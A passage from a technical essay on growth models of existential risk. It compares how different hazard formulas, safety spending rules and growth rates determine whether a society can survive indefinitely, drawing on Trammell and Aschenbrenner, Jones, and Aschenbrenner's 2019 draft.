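Extinction would come far more slowly than under constant elasticity. A society that had survived to the year 1,000 with an annual hazard of 0.25/t, where t is the year, would have a 56% chance of reaching the year 10,000. Under constant elasticity with γ = 0.5, the hazard would stay at 0.5% a year and the chance would be practically zero.

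The change of formula thus moves the condition for survival from "γ above 1" to "γ at least 1". The new condition includes logarithmic utility (γ = 1), a common choice in economics, for which the chance of lasting survival rises from zero to something positive. The result relies on safeguards failing independently, however many society adds. Safeguards that share a weakness would not give the same protection.

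### Protection with a fixed price

Some protection does not have to grow with the number of things it protects against. Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast the monitoring of wastewater for new diseases with safety equipment in laboratories. Monitoring lowers the risk from every relevant experiment by the same proportion, however many experiments are under way, while each laboratory needs its own equipment. The safeguards in the last model were like the equipment. For protection like the monitoring, a natural formula is

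δ = δ₀·e^(−ks)

where s is the amount spent on safety, in units of consumption, and not the share of consumption given up. Each extra outlay of the same size halves the hazard again.

Jones uses this shape for the part of the risk that spending can remove. The exponent in his formula contains total spending, which is spending per person multiplied by population. A larger population can therefore achieve the same proportional reduction at a lower cost per person.

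Jones applies the formula to a single period of danger. The following calculation, which is not in his paper, puts it into the growing economy instead. One more unit of safety spending costs the planner u′(C), the value of an extra unit of consumption, and saves k·δ·v, so at the best choice

u′(C) = k·δ·v

Since u′(C) is C^(−γ), the hazard must equal C^(−γ)/(k·v). The elasticity η in the general rule is kC, which grows as fast as consumption because 1% of a large consumption level buys more protection than 1% of a small one.

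At γ = 0.5, w is constant and the hazard falls at the rate of growth, 2% a year. At γ = 1, it falls slightly faster because w rises linearly. At γ = 1.5, it falls at 3% a year. The hazard falls exponentially for every value of γ, so lasting survival is possible as long as the value of the future is finite.

To keep cutting the hazard by the same percentage each year, the planner only has to raise the safety budget by a fixed amount each year. Because the economy grows exponentially, the share of potential consumption spent on safety goes to zero. The same is true if new technology keeps raising the danger, because the planner can offset each doubling of the danger with another fixed increase in the budget.

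Suppose that the hazard without safety spending is 0.00012·A, as in the simulation, but that each unit of safety spending halves it. One unit is about a ninth of what people could consume today. With γ = 1.5, the planner would be spending about 24 units out of nearly 6,000 by year 400, or 0.4% of potential consumption, and the hazard would be about three in 100 million a year. In the simulation, which assumed constant elasticity, society had given up 97.5% of its potential consumption by then and still faced a hazard of 0.045% a year.

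The condition on γ therefore comes from how the cost of safety changes as people get richer. Under constant elasticity, each 1% cut in the hazard costs the same proportion of consumption, however rich people are. They keep paying only if the value of the future, measured in years of consumption, keeps rising, which depends on γ. If the cost is instead a fixed amount, it becomes a trivial share of a rich society's consumption, and people will pay it even if they still value extra consumption highly.

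It is optimistic to assume that halving the hazard will always cost the same amount. The cost may rise as the economy grows, because a larger economy may have more laboratories, more kinds of dangerous equipment and more people able to misuse them. Suppose instead that each halving costs 10% of potential consumption. A society could then afford at most ten halvings, even if it consumed nothing, and could never bring the hazard below about a thousandth of its unprotected level. The hazard still falls exponentially with spending, but spending is now measured as a share of the economy, which cannot exceed 100%.

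*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a related formula in a model of the period in which AI capability grows rapidly. In that model, the hazard falls exponentially as the stock of safety knowledge grows. At the model's reference level of effort, safety research adds about 0.086 to that stock each month, which would halve the hazard at any given capability about every eight months. Society doesn't have to buy lasting knowledge again every year, unlike the protection from the yearly outlays considered here.

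### Danger that no spending removes

In all the formulas so far that allow lasting survival, enough spending can bring the hazard as close to zero as the planner likes. If there is also a constant hazard f that spending cannot affect, cumulative risk grows without limit, and the chance of surviving to date t is at most e^(−ft). Lasting survival is then impossible, whatever the curvature of utility and however much society spends.

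The planner's behaviour barely changes. Because f doesn't depend on consumption, it adds nothing to the benefit of giving up another 1% of consumption. It only makes later well-being less likely to arrive, which affects the planner's choices exactly as a higher discount rate would. A planner with a discount rate of 2% and an irremovable hazard of 0.1% a year follows the same policy as one with a discount rate of 2.1% and no irremovable hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this equivalence when they let the discount rate ρ include unavoidable natural risk.

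At γ = 1.5, raising ρ from 2% to 2.1% lowers the maximum value of the future from 100 to about 95. Under constant elasticity, this makes the removable part of the hazard about 4% higher at late dates. The two societies have very similar safety budgets, but one may last indefinitely while the other has at most a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study extinction risk as a source of impatience. They find that this risk must be part of the discount rate, whereas people can partly or fully hedge against their own deaths by having children. They conclude that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to invest in avoiding it.

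Under the planner's rule, a society that faces more danger should spend less on safety only if most of the extra danger can't be removed by spending. If spending can remove it, the society should spend more. In an economy with constant consumption, for example, the benefit of cutting the hazard δ by 1% is proportional to δ/(ρ + δ). With ρ at 2%, this benefit nearly doubles when the hazard rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, because there is twice as much risk to remove and the future is worth only a little less.

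An irremovable part of the risk does much less damage when people face the risk only once. Jones assumes in his baseline case that the chance of extinction from AI over ten years is 1% without any safety spending, and that spending can remove at most half of it. The other 0.5% adds no risk after the ten years. It does reduce what people will pay for safety, because removing the whole risk would be worth about 1.2 years of GDP to them and removing half is worth only 0.6. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety throughout the ten years, even though the planner places no value on future generations.

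The part of the hazard that spending cannot remove might also grow as technology advances. This would fit Thorstad's objection that the growth of technology drives the most worrying risks. If 99% of the hazard in the simulation responds to spending and 1% does not, that 1% is today only about one in 90,000 a year, out of a total of 0.11%. It grows at 2% a year, along with technology.

Even if the planner removed the other 99% of the hazard at once, the remaining 1% would leave a 37% chance of surviving for about 375 years. That 1% starts at 0.0000108 a year and grows at 2% a year, so the cumulative hazard after t years is 0.00054·(e^(0.02t) − 1), which reaches 1 at that point. The yearly hazard would stop rising only if technological growth halted, and even then it would stay above zero, so extinction would eventually be certain.

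At moderate levels of spending, this society would look like one in which β is well above α. The difference would appear only after it had removed most of the danger that responds to spending. Extra safety spending would then achieve less and less, while new technology kept adding to the hazard. Evidence from the early, easy reductions in risk could therefore be badly misleading.

### Danger that a finite outlay removes completely

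The opposite possibility is that society can buy complete safety from a danger and still have something left to consume. For instance, if a class of weapons is the only source of some danger, dismantling all of them and preventing anyone from rebuilding them would end it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude such cases by assuming that the hazard is above zero whenever consumption is above zero. The results in this part are again calculated from the planner's rule and do not appear in their paper.

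Suppose that spending an amount s̄ every year brings the hazard from δ₀ to exactly zero, and that every part of this outlay removes the same amount of hazard. The planner will pay for the last part of it if

s̄/C ≤ δ₀·w

where C is what people consume after paying. The left side is the cost as a fraction of consumption, and the right side is the benefit in years of consumption. With δ₀ at 0.1% a year and w at 200, the planner buys complete safety once it costs no more than a fifth of what people consume.

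Because s̄ is a fixed amount and consumption grows, the left side falls towards zero while the right side does not. So for every value of γ, the hazard is exactly zero from some date onwards. Cumulative risk is finite because all of it comes before that date.

Spending drives the hazard to zero, however, only if the last part of it is worth its cost. Suppose the hazard is δ₀·(1 − s/s̄)², so that the effect of extra spending falls to zero as s approaches s̄. The planner then never spends the full s̄, because the last bit would cost something and achieve almost nothing. The gap 1 − s/s̄ shrinks at 2% a year for γ of 0.5 and at 3% for γ of 1.5. The hazard is proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls at 4% or 6% a year. Lasting survival is still possible, even though the hazard never reaches zero.

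The result changes again if the price of safety is proportional to the size of the economy. Suppose complete safety always costs a fraction q of potential consumption, leaving 1 − q to consume, and paying any share of this cost again removes the same share of a constant hazard. The planner pays the full cost if q/(1 − q) is no more than δ₀·w.

With γ at 1 or above, w grows without limit, so the planner will eventually pay any share of potential consumption short of all of it for complete safety. With γ = 0.5, w levels off at about 200, so at a hazard of 0.1% a year the planner buys complete safety only if it costs no more than a sixth of potential consumption. If it costs more, society leaves some of the hazard in place for ever, even though it could afford to remove it all.

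### Several dangers at once

A society faces several dangers, which may respond differently to spending. A fixed outlay might control some, while others require safeguards on every unit of consumption. If the dangers arise separately, their hazards add up, and so do their cumulative risks. The total cumulative risk is therefore finite only if the cumulative risk from each danger is finite. If spending can't remove part of the hazard from even one danger, lasting survival is impossible, even if society has eliminated all the others.

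The table compares the hazard's responses to spending for ρ = g = 2%. "Yes" and "no" show whether lasting survival is possible. The constant-elasticity row with β above α uses α = 1 and β = 2. An asterisk marks an outcome calculated above rather than taken from a paper.

| How the hazard responds to spending | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity, β above α | settles at 0.5% a year: no | falls like 1/t: no | falls 0.4% a year: yes |
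| Constant elasticity, β equal to α | settles above zero: no* | settles above zero: no* | settles above zero: no |
| Constant elasticity, β below α | rises without limit: no* | rises without limit: no* | rises without limit: no* |
| Independent safeguards on each unit of consumption | falls like 1/t: no* | falls like 1/t²: yes* | falls 1% a year: yes |
| Each halving costs a fixed amount | falls 2% a year: yes* | falls about 2% a year: yes* | falls 3% a year: yes* |
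| Any response, plus a constant irremovable hazard | stays above zero: no | stays above zero: no | stays above zero: no |
| A fixed outlay removes all danger, with no tailing off | reaches zero: yes* | reaches zero: yes* | reaches zero: yes* |

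## How fast growth must be for cumulative risk to stay finite

Most of the results so far assume that technology grows exponentially, but growth may slow down, and nobody knows the true hazard formula. For γ above 1, Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove results that cover many hazard formulas and almost any path along which technology keeps advancing. Roughly, they find that lasting survival is possible if consumption eventually grows faster than t^(1/(γ−1)), which is t² when γ = 1.5.

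### What the theorems assume

Technology must keep advancing and eventually pass every level, but it can do so at any speed. The hazard must change smoothly and be above zero whenever people consume anything. It must also fall to zero as the consumption share does, so a society that devoted all its output to safety would face no risk.

There are two more conditions. First, a society can always refuse a new technology, keep its old level of consumption and be no less safe than before. Second, each extra bit of safety spending removes no more hazard than the bit before it. The appendix calls this second condition "concavity", but the surrounding text and the proofs use convexity.

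The theorems rest on the strong assumption that giving up all consumption would remove all risk. The assumption applies at every level of technology, including today's, so people could make themselves as safe as they liked by consuming little enough. That isn't obviously true of a world that already knows how to build nuclear weapons. If some of the hazard can't be removed, the theorems don't apply, and lasting survival is impossible anyway.

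In other ways the assumptions are looser than the constant-elasticity formula. They allow new technology to lower the hazard even if the consumption share stays the same, as better vaccines might.

### When consumption stops growing

Suppose people's consumption stays at some level C while technology keeps advancing. To decide whether to give them one more unit, the planner compares the well-being it adds, C^(−γ), with the damage it does by raising the hazard a little. That damage is the rise in the hazard multiplied by the value of the future, v.

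Proposition 4 compares the gain with the damage when technology is very advanced and consumption is very high. If the gain is at least as large as the damage, the planner lets consumption grow without limit. Otherwise, consumption either settles at a finite level or fluctuates forever. The comparison uses the maximum value of v, 1/(ρ(γ − 1)), which is 100 in the running example. This is the right value for testing whether endless growth is best, because such growth would bring well-being close to its upper limit and the hazard close to zero.

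Because safety spending has diminishing returns, each further unit of consumption at a given technology level adds at least as much hazard as the one before, while its value to people falls like C^(−γ). If the added hazard stays above some positive level however advanced technology becomes, the harm from another unit exceeds its value once consumption is high enough. Consumption therefore grows without limit only if advancing technology drives the added hazard towards zero. Under constant elasticity, this happens when β is above α. When β equals α, technology doesn't reduce the hazard each unit adds, and consumption eventually stops growing.

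Under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption of diminishing returns, a lower discount rate can't switch a society from endless growth to stagnation, although they remark that it could. The ratio of damage to gain tends either to zero or to infinity as consumption rises, and changing ρ only multiplies that ratio by a constant. Changing ρ can, however, change the level at which consumption stops. In the earlier example with β and α both equal to 1, consumption stops at about 24 when ρ is 2% and at about 16 when ρ is 1%.

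### Why endless growth makes the hazard vanish

Proposition 5 links consumption to the hazard. The general form of the planner's rule was C^(1−γ) = η·δ·v, where η is the percentage by which the hazard falls when people consume 1% less. Since consuming nothing would remove the whole hazard, and later cuts remove no more than earlier ones, the first 1% cut must remove at least 1% of it. So η is at least 1, and

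δ ≤ C^(1−γ)/v

This limit also holds while the planner spends nothing on safety, because the gain from consumption is then at least as large as the damage. As C grows without bound, C^(1−γ) goes to zero. The value of the future doesn't fall, because society can always refuse new technology and carry on as before. The hazard must therefore go to zero too.

With ρ = 2% and γ = 1.5, a planner will tolerate a hazard of at most about 0.12% a year when consumption is 100 times the level at which life is no better than death. At 10,000 times that level, the maximum is about 0.01% a year. These limits hold for every hazard formula that meets the assumptions.

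If consumption doesn't grow without limit, C^(1−γ) doesn't go to zero. The hazard doesn't either, provided two conditions hold. First, η must have an upper limit, because otherwise ever more responsive safeguards could drive the hazard to zero without growth in consumption. Second, a 1% advance in technology must not by itself lower the hazard by γ − 1 per cent or more (0.5% in the example). This ensures that the planner eventually spends something on safety, so the rule holds as an equation.

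### How fast is fast enough

Cumulative risk is the area under the hazard curve, which can be infinite even if the hazard falls to zero. If consumption grows like t^p, the upper limit on the hazard falls like t^(−p(γ−1)), and the area under that limit is finite if p is above 1/(γ − 1). Consumption must therefore grow faster than t when γ = 2, t² when γ = 1.5, and t¹⁰ when γ = 1.1.

Exponential growth eventually outpaces all of these, but so does some growth whose annual rate keeps falling. At γ = 1.5, consumption proportional to t³ grows fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite, even though its growth rate falls from about 3% a year in year 100 to about 0.3% in year 1,000.

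Proposition 6 addresses whether the planner, who chooses consumption, would choose such a path. It again compares the gain from extra consumption with the damage, this time along paths close to t^(1/(γ−1)). If the gain still exceeds the damage on a slightly faster path, the planner chooses an even faster one, and survival is possible. If the damage already exceeds the gain on a slightly slower path, consumption grows too slowly, and extinction is certain as long as η has an upper limit.

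### Technology that slows down

Suppose technology grows only like t^k, so that its growth rate is k/t and shrinks towards zero. Under constant elasticity with γ above 1, the hazard eventually falls at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of technology. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5 that fraction is a fifth, so the hazard falls like t^(−k/5). Lasting survival requires k to be above 5. In general it requires

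k > (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1))

The December 2024 paper has α − β in the denominator. This appears to be a mistake, because it would make the threshold −5 in the example and contradict the paper's own formula for how fast the hazard falls.

The table compares five societies with γ = 1.5 whose technology is growing at 2% a year today. For simplicity, the hazard starts at 0.1% and falls at its long-run rate from the beginning.

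| Technology grows like | Growth rate after 1,000 years | Hazard falls | Survival to 10,000 years | Lasting survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t⁴ | 0.33% a year | like t^(−0.8) | 30% | 0 |
| t⁵ | 0.40% a year | like 1/t | 40% | 0 |
| t⁶ | 0.46% a year | like t^(−1.2) | 47% | 22% |
| t¹⁰ | 0.67% a year | like t^(−2) | 62% | 61% |
| an exponential | 2% a year | 0.4% a year | 78% | 78% |

After a thousand years, the society in the top row has a technology level about 1,300 times today's, its planner is spending heavily on safety, and its hazard is falling toward zero. It is still certain to die out, even though γ is above 1. The earlier condition on γ was enough for survival only because technology grew exponentially.

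A higher γ lowers the threshold. With the same α and β, k must be above 3 at γ = 2 and above 2 at γ = 3, but it must be above 1 however high γ is. Technology that grows only linearly therefore never makes lasting survival possible in this example.

Better safeguards lower the threshold much further. The paper doesn't apply the planner's rule to the other hazard formulas, but the same method works for them. With independent safeguards on each unit of consumption, the consumption share still falls towards zero, but so slowly that consumption grows almost as fast as technology. At γ = 1.5, k only has to be above 2. If each halving of the hazard costs a fixed amount, the hazard falls like C^(−γ) and k only has to be above two-thirds.

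### Why stopping doesn't help

State risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous technology exists, so a society that permanently stops advancing has no chance of lasting survival. Going backwards wouldn't help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would then live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again. If this cycle repeated enough times, one of those dangers would presumably end in catastrophe.

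A reader in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, objected that the hazard would drop to near zero if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. This is a fair objection to the size of the hazard in the model, since some of today's risk may well come from research and would end if research stopped. But existing nuclear arsenals would remain.

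Suppose halting growth cut the hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year. The chance of surviving 10,000 years would then be 37%, better than the 30% in the top row of the table, but the chance of surviving forever would still be zero. Stopping would be safe forever only if the remaining hazard were exactly zero, as it would be if all risk came from introducing new technologies.

### What faster growth can change

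Cumulative risk is usually a sum over time, but it can also be a sum over technology levels, where each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time society spends there. A society that moves faster through the same levels spends less time at each dangerous one. Gan describes the reverse effect in a model of AI development, where slowing down spreads the same capability gains over more months and so adds state hazard.

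In Proposition 7, Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that if cumulative risk is finite, any such acceleration lowers it. The reduction is at least as large as the time saved would produce by itself. It can be larger, because a planner who expects faster growth values the future more and may tighten safety policy now.

If cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference to the chance of lasting survival, because it changes the time spent at only a limited range of technology levels. That removes a finite amount of risk and leaves an infinite amount. A permanent acceleration can make the total finite, but only if the speed-up keeps growing. If the t⁴ society in the table moved twice as fast through every technology level, it would halve the risk at each level, but its cumulative risk would still be infinite. A society that switched from the t⁴ path to the t⁶ path would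 gain almost no speed at first. By the time its technology level was 1,300 times today's, it would be advancing about 1.8 times as fast as it would have on the old path, and this ratio would keep rising without limit. Its chance of lasting survival would rise from zero to 22%.

When β equals α, even this doesn't work, because the planner stops consumption from growing however fast technology advances.

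A sudden jump in technology isn't always an acceleration in this sense. Suppose technology will stand still for 99 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year, with no safety spending, and then grow at 2% a year. A discovery today that permanently raises technology by 10% also raises the hazard by 10% throughout the standstill, which adds about 0.01 to cumulative risk. It later lets society skip about five years of growth, which subtracts only about 0.005. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case like this to show that a higher level of technology can increase risk when growth isn't exponential.

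Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract of their December 2025 version that technological development involves no trade-off between consumption and cumulative risk when growth is below the rate that minimises risk. A society growing that slowly could become both richer and safer by speeding up.

### When safety follows a timetable

The results with a planner depend on safety policy responding to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which policy doesn't respond. The hazard is proportional to A·x, but x now stands for policies and tools that improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology. A rough example would be treaties that take a generation to negotiate however fast research advances.

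In the example, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and x falls like (1 + t/1000)^(−2). If technology grows like (1 + t/1000)^0.5, the hazard falls like (1 + t/1000)^(−1.5), and the chance of lasting survival is 14%. If technology instead grows like (1 + t/1000)^1.5, the hazard falls only like (1 + t/1000)^(−0.5). Society then has less than a 1% chance of reaching the year 10,000 and no chance of lasting survival. Faster growth makes the cumulative risk infinite because the same safety programme, though sufficient for slower growth, no longer reduces the hazard fast enough.

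2PM's article claims that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". But the example requires only that safety measures fail to keep pace with technology, which is not an unusual assumption.

Even with a responsive planner, Proposition 7 covers only an acceleration that moves society faster along the same path, so that every technology arrives sooner. Policies often speed up some technologies and not others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

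## Dividing research between consumption and safety

In the model in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, society chooses what to invent as well as how much to consume. Some research makes consumption cheaper, and some makes safety cheaper. Depending on how the hazard responds to consumption and safety, safety research may contain it with very few people working on it, or may fail to even with nearly everyone working on it.

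### Four kinds of work

The population grows at a rate n. Each person is either a worker, who makes goods with existing ideas, or a scientist, who adds new ideas, and each serves either consumption or safety. Safety goods include pollution control, arms-control treaties and protective equipment in laboratories. Aschenbrenner writes the hazard as

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−μ)

where C is now the total consumption of the whole society and H is its total output of safety goods. One per cent more consumption raises the hazard by ε per cent, and one per cent more safety goods lowers it by μ per cent. (Aschenbrenner's own symbol for μ is β, which already has another meaning here.) He uses totals because the chance that an engineered pathogen escapes depends on how much hazardous biotechnology there is, however many people share its benefits.

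If C and H both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−μ). Aschenbrenner calls ε − μ the scale effect of existential risk, and it is the main difference between his model and the 2016 Jones model he built on. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth in Jones's model only competes with safety for researchers, while in Aschenbrenner's model a larger economy can be more dangerous in itself.

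Ideas come from scientists and from earlier ideas. With S scientists and a stock of I ideas in a field, S^λ·I^φ new ideas appear each year, where λ is at most 1 and φ is below 1. The stock therefore grows at a rate of S^λ/I^(1−φ). This rate can stay constant only if I grows at λn/(1−φ), so that the top and bottom of the fraction keep pace. A worker's output is I^θ, which gives long-run growth in output per person of

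g = R·n, with R = θλ/(1−φ)

R measures the returns to research. A population that is 1% larger eventually makes each of its members R% more productive. Aschenbrenner assumes the same R for both fields. The examples below use n = 1% and R = 2, so g is again 2%.

### Fixed shares

Suppose first that society never changes the shares of workers and scientists who serve safety. Consumption and safety goods per person then both grow at g, their totals grow at g + n, and the hazard grows at

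(ε − μ)(g + n)

If ε is below μ, the hazard falls exponentially and lasting survival is possible, even though nobody has responded to the danger. If ε equals μ, the hazard stays constant. If ε is above μ, the hazard grows exponentially and catastrophe is certain.

Aschenbrenner thinks the last case probably describes our world. Output and technological risk both seem to have risen many times over in the past century, while the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. If risk grew even though safety's share did not shrink, the formula implies that ε is greater than μ. But he had no good data on safety spending, and the formula fits that history poorly. It implies that a society with no safety goods faces an infinite hazard, yet the world before nuclear weapons spent almost nothing on preventing human extinction and was in little danger of causing it.

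### Letting the shares change

Now let a planner with discount rate ρ choose the shares. The rule δ = 1/(η·w) still applies, where w is the value of the future in years of current consumption and η is the percentage by which the hazard falls when people consume 1% less. If a fraction ℓ of workers serve consumption, moving some of them to safety gives

η = ε + μ·ℓ/(1 − ℓ)

In his simulation, Aschenbrenner aimed to have about 95% of workers in consumption today, with ε = 0.4 and μ = 0.3. Moving 1% of those consumption workers to safety would raise the output of safety goods, H, by 19% and cut the hazard by about 5.5%. When nearly everyone already works on safety, moving 1% of the remaining consumption workers adds almost nothing to H, so the hazard falls only through the lost consumption, by 0.4%. η therefore falls towards ε as society shifts into safety, and from then on only a rising w can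 lower the hazard.

Whether the planner shifts people into safety at all depends on two rates. The benefit of safety is proportional to δ·w. For γ above 1, w grows at (γ − 1)g if consumption grows at g. With fixed shares and ε below μ, the hazard falls at (μ − ε)(g + n). The two rates are equal when

γ = 1 + (μ − ε)(1 + 1/R)

Proposition 2 covers values of γ above this threshold, with ε at or below μ. There the value of life outpaces the fall in risk, and the shares of workers and scientists who serve consumption both decline exponentially towards zero. Consumption per person grows at

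g · [μ + (μ − ε)/R]/(γ + ε − 1)

and the hazard falls at γ − 1 times that rate. With ε = μ = 2 and γ = 1.5, consumption grows at 1.6% a year and the hazard falls at 0.8%, where fixed shares would have left it constant.

Proposition 3 covers values of γ below the threshold when ε is below μ. As the hazard falls, safety becomes less urgent and the planner moves people back to consumption, so safety's share tends to zero. The hazard still falls exponentially, but more slowly than it would with fixed shares. With ε = 2 and μ = 3, for example, the threshold is 2.5. Fixed shares would lower the hazard by 3% a year, while a planner with γ = 0.5 would lower it by only 0.3%. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year and fell at these rates throughout, the chance of lasting survival would be 97% with fixed shares and 72% with the planner. The planner prefers the slower decline because people can consume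 more now, and the lost safety lies mostly in a future to which the planner gives little weight.

With ε above μ, the planner has to move people into safety merely to stop the hazard from growing. Proposition 5 shows that this succeeds if γ is above 1 and

(ε − μ)/μ < R

The growth formulas are the same as in Proposition 2. For ε = 2, μ = 4/3 and γ = 1.5, the hazard would grow by 2% a year if the shares were fixed, but the planner makes it fall by 0.4% a year.

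In the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner explained to a reader of the draft how consumption can keep growing if the share of people who produce it goes to zero. The number of consumption scientists still rises, because the population grows faster than their share shrinks. In the last example, the share falls by 0.4% a year and the population grows by 1%, so the number of these scientists grows by 0.6%. With R = 2, that makes consumption workers 1.2% more productive each year. After subtracting the 0.4% decline in their share, consumption per person grows by 0.8% a year.

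If γ is 1 or less, this shift into safety is too slow to prevent extinction (Proposition 6). When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/log C, or like 1/t if consumption grows exponentially, and extinction is still certain. The draft's formula for the hazard's long-run level when γ is below 1 has a sign error, carried over from its expression for the value of the future. For γ = 0.5 in this example, the error makes no difference at ρ = 2%, where the hazard settles at 0.5% a year. At ρ = 1%, the draft's formula gives 0.3%, but the correct figure is 0.17%.

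The table applies these results to ε = 2, with n = 1% and ρ = g = 2%. "Yes" and "no" again show whether lasting survival is possible.

| μ | Fixed shares | Optimal shares, γ = 0.5 | Optimal shares, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | falls 3% a year: yes | falls 0.3% a year: yes | falls 1.2% a year: yes |
| 2 | constant: no | constant: no | falls 0.8% a year: yes |
| 4/3 | grows 2% a year: no | settles at 0.5% a year: no | falls 0.4% a year: yes |
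| 2/3 | grows 4% a year: no | settles above zero: no | settles above zero: no |
| 1/2 | grows 4.5% a year: no | rises without limit: no | rises without limit: no |

### The path from here

Aschenbrenner's simulation sets γ = 1.5, ε = 0.4, μ = 0.3 and R = 1.8, with a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. The planner first moves workers into safety, and only later scientists. The hazard keeps rising long after this shift begins, because the growing economy still adds more danger than the extra safety goods remove. Aschenbrenner warns that we would probably see only rising risk even over a few hundred years around the present, which makes the predicted fall very hard to test.

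The chance of lasting survival from today is about 19%, compared with 65% in the 2024 simulation. Part of the difference arises because, with these parameter values, the hazard falls by only 0.24% a year in the long run.

He also simulated thirty years of population growth at 2% instead of 1%, which leaves society permanently larger and richer. The hazard is higher at first, and even hundreds of years later, someone looking back would conclude that the extra growth had been a mistake. But people also become willing to pay for safety sooner, and the chance of lasting survival rises by 1.5 percentage points. By contrast, forty years of 2% population growth followed by forty years of none lower the chance by about 0.17 points, because society bears the extra risk without ending up richer.

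### When nearly everyone works on safety and it isn't enough

The last two rows of the table are Aschenbrenner's bleakest result. Suppose that almost everybody works on safety and that consumption per person stays constant. Better safety technology then lowers the hazard by μ·R·n a year, while population growth raises it by (ε − μ)·n, because C and H both grow with the number of people. The hazard rises in spite of all this effort if

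(ε − μ)/μ > R

The growth rate n cancels out, so slower population growth doesn't change the condition as long as the population keeps growing exponentially. The discount rate doesn't affect it either. Society could still hold the hazard down by making everyone steadily poorer, but life would eventually be worse than death. Under Proposition 7, there is therefore no sustainable path, and catastrophe is certain. If the two sides are exactly equal (Proposition 8), consumption per person levels off, the hazard stays constant, and catastrophe is again certain.

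How plausible this is depends on R, which Aschenbrenner, drawing on earlier work, puts between 0.5 and 2 for the economy as a whole. Catastrophe is unavoidable once ε reaches three times μ if R = 2, or one and a half times μ if R = 0.5. He leans towards the lower value of R because research on many industries has found that new ideas are getting much harder to find, and he calls unavoidable catastrophe "surprisingly possible". His example for R = 2, with ε = 1.5 and μ = 0.5, lies exactly on the boundary. His 2020 abstract no longer includes the warning that catastrophe might be impossible to avert.

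The result is less general than he makes it sound. In his equations, a constant number of scientists still adds S^λ·I^φ ideas a year, so the stock of ideas grows without limit, like t^(1/(1−φ)), even though its growth rate tends to zero. His equations therefore don't support his claim that halting population growth would bring only temporary relief because safety technology would stop improving and the hazard would stay constant.

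In the simulation φ is 5/6 and θ is 1, which makes safety goods grow like t⁶. If ε rises from 0.4 to 1 and nothing else changes, catastrophe is unavoidable with a growing population, since 0.7/0.3 is above 1.8. With a constant population, constant consumption and a constant number of safety scientists, the hazard would fall like t^(−1.8), fast enough for lasting survival. But because the planner is impatient, it would not choose this path at γ = 1.5. People would take part of the gain as extra consumption, and the hazard would fall no faster than t^(−0.6), which is too slow for lasting survival.

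### What the later model left out

In 2024 Trammell and Aschenbrenner dropped the population, the scientists and the separate stock of safety ideas, yet surprisingly little of the long-run behaviour changed. If the later model's parameters are set to

β = ε and α = (ε − μ)(1 + 1/R)

with the same γ and g, both models give the same long-run growth of consumption per person and the same decline in the hazard whenever γ and ε − μ are positive and γ is above 1. Neither paper contains this translation, but it follows from their growth formulas. The third row of the table becomes the familiar case of α = 1 and β = 2. The later assumption that α is positive corresponds to ε being above μ, and the condition that β must be above α turns into (ε − μ)/μ < R. Aschenbrenner's impossibility result thus survives in the later model as the case in which β is below α.

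The discussion of the draft may have prompted the change. Trammell, who had supervised the work, proposed a growth model that didn't depend on population growth. He also wanted to separate the effect of population on the hazard from ε − μ, since some dangers may depend on spending per person. Other readers thought that risk should depend partly on technology. One of them remarked that once people know how to build a dangerous AI system, it may not matter whether there are a hundred copies or one. In the later model, technology grows independently of population and raises the hazard directly.

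The simpler model can't represent a change in the direction of research. In the earlier model, a subsidy for safety research alone would raise H without raising C, which would lower the hazard at once.

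## Risk that comes with each new technology

Most of the danger so far has come from technologies that society already has, such as nuclear weapons. Other dangers arise only when someone tries something new. If physicists smash particles together at higher energies than ever before, any risk lies in the first experiments and ends once they have gone well. This is called step risk, or transition risk. If all risk were step risk, a society could bring its hazard to exactly zero without any safety spending by trying nothing new.

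In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which could destroy the society that draws them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this comparison alongside a growth model that expresses the same idea in equations.

### Russian roulette

That model comes from *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016), a paper on how growth theory changes when new technologies can kill people. In the paper's 2013 draft, each generation lives for one period and makes a single choice. It can do research, which will probably raise its consumption by a fixed percentage but has a small chance of killing it, or it can stop and live safely on what it has. Jones calls this a "Russian roulette" model of growth.

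Trammell and Aschenbrenner restate the model with technology that grows continuously. The hazard is π times the growth rate of technology, so equal proportional advances carry equal risk. With π = 0.01, a 1% advance carries a one in 10,000 chance of extinction, and a doubling carries a total risk of about 0.7%, whether it takes ten years or a thousand.

Suppose people consume everything they can, and the planner considers one more 1% advance from technology level A. If it goes well, well-being will be higher by A^(1−γ)/100 in every later year. If it goes badly, which has a probability of π/100, people lose u(A) in every later year. The planner should stop where these are equal:

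A^(1−γ) = π · u(A)

The discount rate has dropped out, because the gain and the loss both last forever. Substituting the formula for well-being and solving for A gives the stopping level:

Â = ((π + γ − 1)/π)^(1/(γ−1))

Jones's 2010 draft of *Life and Growth* contains an equivalent formula.

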